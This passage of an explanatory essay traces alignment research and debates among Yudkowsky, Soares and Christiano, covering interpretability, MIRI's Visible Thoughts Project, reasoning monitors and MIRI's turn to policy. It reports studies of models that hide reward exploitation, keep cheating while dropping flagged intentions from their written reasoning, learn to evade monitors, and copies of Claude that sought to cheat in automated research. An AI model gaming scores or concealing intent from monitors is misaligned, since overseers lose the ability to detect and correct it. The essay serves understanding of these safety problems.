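His center offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and paid out $274,000 for partial ideas, but nobody solved the problem. Researchers have made more progress on a simpler version. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful conditions, and 75 percent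 on questions harder than the ones used to train it. This shows that a model's internal activity can contain a correct answer that its output doesn't give, and that people can sometimes extract it. However, the researchers already knew the answers, and the models had no incentive to hide them.

### Reading the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its internal workings. Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, led an effort called Circuits that traced how small groups of artificial neurons recognize things such as curves or dogs' heads. Yudkowsky said this work was exceptional but would be "far too little" and too late. He imagined researchers finding an interesting pattern in layer 47 of a network when they needed to know whether the AGI was planning to kill them.

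MIRI still wanted the work to continue. Soares fully endorsed more of it, but thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on the difficult concepts of a very capable AI, that AI happened to be easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools gave people enough understanding to aim it. He doubted all three. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was "unreasonably pessimistic" about the field and knew little about it. He said Yudkowsky tended to find fault with one way of using the tools, when future researchers will be free to choose another.

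Researchers have since identified much more than curves. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity into features that each have one meaning. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased that feature's activation, the model wrote responses as if it were the bridge.

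Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to Yudkowsky's question of whether an AI is plotting in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. So people can sometimes answer a small version of Yudkowsky's question, at least when they know there is something to find.

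Interpretability research has also had disappointments. In 2025 Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude composed rhymes and added numbers, but its method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Google DeepMind's team reported in March that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler classifier at detecting harmful requests, and moved most of its effort to other work. In December the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favor of partial methods that help with particular safety problems.

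Anthropic remains more ambitious. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that it aimed to have, by 2027, interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how far the field would get in five years, but DeepMind's retreat is close to what Soares feared when he said that researchers were aiming at lower, more achievable targets.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

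In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether language models are easier to understand when trained to write down their thoughts. It chose text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next, because the models were best at English prose and because an introspective author can explain why a story goes one way or another.

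MIRI wanted authors to write about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each. Each step would have about 250 words of the dungeon master's thoughts and 50 words of story. The thoughts would cover what was happening in the fictional world, what the story needed, and facts to remember later. In MIRI's sample, the dungeon master notes that a student who shouted is a fire mage attacking a zombie, something the player does not yet know. The collection would total 30 million words and take perhaps 20 years of authors' time.

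MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and a total of $1 million for the next hundred. At 300,000 words each, the first ten would earn less than seven cents a word. MIRI planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 on the adventures. It hoped that people could predict the story by reading the model's thoughts, and that changing a thought would change the story to match.

Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence quickly. They had tried to run the project privately in mid-2021 and found it too slow. They also hoped the money would attract someone who could lead projects without much supervision, because they thought a shortage of such people limited MIRI most.

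Neither hope came true. MIRI received an acceptable partial adventure in January 2022, cut the pay to $10 a step the next year, and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the field had moved on and a dataset useful in 2022 might not be useful two years later.

In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that a large model will write out its reasoning after seeing about eight worked examples. This raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 percent. Soares had guessed correctly that written thoughts might make models more capable, but it took a handful of examples instead of 30 million words.

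### Monitoring written reasoning

Developers can look for signs of misbehavior in what a reasoning model writes before it answers. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using a weaker model to look for cheating on programming tasks. The weaker model caught 95 percent of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions.

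They then penalized the model for thoughts that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to. In his comments to Carlsmith, Soares had described a laboratory that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans disappear, but removes only the appearance of them. The experiment reproduced this on a small scale. It also supports Christiano's argument that researchers can study how an AI learns to look aligned before any AI is dangerous.

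Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints at the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more encouraging result for tasks hard enough that a model must write out its steps to succeed. Their models could learn to get past a monitor, but only with a lot of help.

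In July 2025 more than forty researchers from several laboratories and institutes called this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity" and asked developers not to train models in ways that would undermine it. This is hard to do in practice. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its scoring code in about 8 percent of its reinforcement-learning episodes. Nobody knows how much this affected what the model writes.

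MIRI had wanted models to learn to write out their thoughts from human authors who were trying to be open about their thinking. Developers reward today's models for right answers rather than for understandable reasoning. The models' reasoning has still mostly stayed readable so far, a lucky result that Yudkowsky had not counted on.

### Letting AI do the research

Christiano expected AI to help with alignment research, by generating ideas and finding flaws in them, well before it could overpower anyone. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea in July 2023, when it created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when both leaders left, as MIRI noted in June 2024.

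Anthropic has since tried the idea on a problem the team had studied. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers measure how much of its ability the stronger model then shows. If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 80 when trained on correct labels but 75 when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap between 60 and 80. The setup stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are.

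In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had recovered 23 percent of the gap after a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared their findings reached 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000. The copies' best method worked nearly as well on new mathematics problems but only about half as well on code, and it made no significant difference on a production model. Some copies also looked for ways to cheat. On coding problems, for example, one ran the programs to read off the right answers.

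The result supports Christiano's view in areas where researchers have a score to improve. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that people can't tell good alignment research from bad, because the hard parts of the problem have no score. An AI that produces a thousand plausible papers would make the good research even harder to identify.

### From research to politics

In the 2021 chat, a guest asked whether making the public afraid of AI research might help. Yudkowsky thought it would use up a lot of goodwill, bring a delay of a few months or years with no plan for using it, and perhaps lead officials to conclude that their own country must build AGI first. He said Earth was never going to halt its computing industry. Soares wrote in 2022 that good enough global coordination would be enough to succeed, but he did not think it was achievable. He called the technical problem "normally hard"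 and thought humanity would fail mainly because so few people were working on it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected and made them think that someone might build a dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas. ChatGPT also got the public talking about AI. In March 2023, a week after an open letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that only an indefinite worldwide moratorium would be enough.

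MIRI followed him, announcing in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. It kept some technical research but began hiring writers and a governance team. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and had reserves for about two more years. Christiano had also gone into policy by then, as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

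MIRI's call for a halt only partly reversed Yudkowsky's 2021 position. He objected then that a short delay would not lead to any outcome in which people survive, whereas MIRI now asks for a halt long enough for the world to find another way forward. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Yudkowsky's fears about how officials would react remain, since governments still talk of AI as a race.

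Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI argues in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments stop the development of superintelligent AI, and its research leaders put the chance above 90 percent if governments don't act soon. A critical response, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that such confidence is unjustified and has made the danger harder to take seriously. The case for a halt doesn't require a probability that high. Christiano has never accepted one, but he thinks an AI takeover is likely enough that he has spent his career trying to prevent it.
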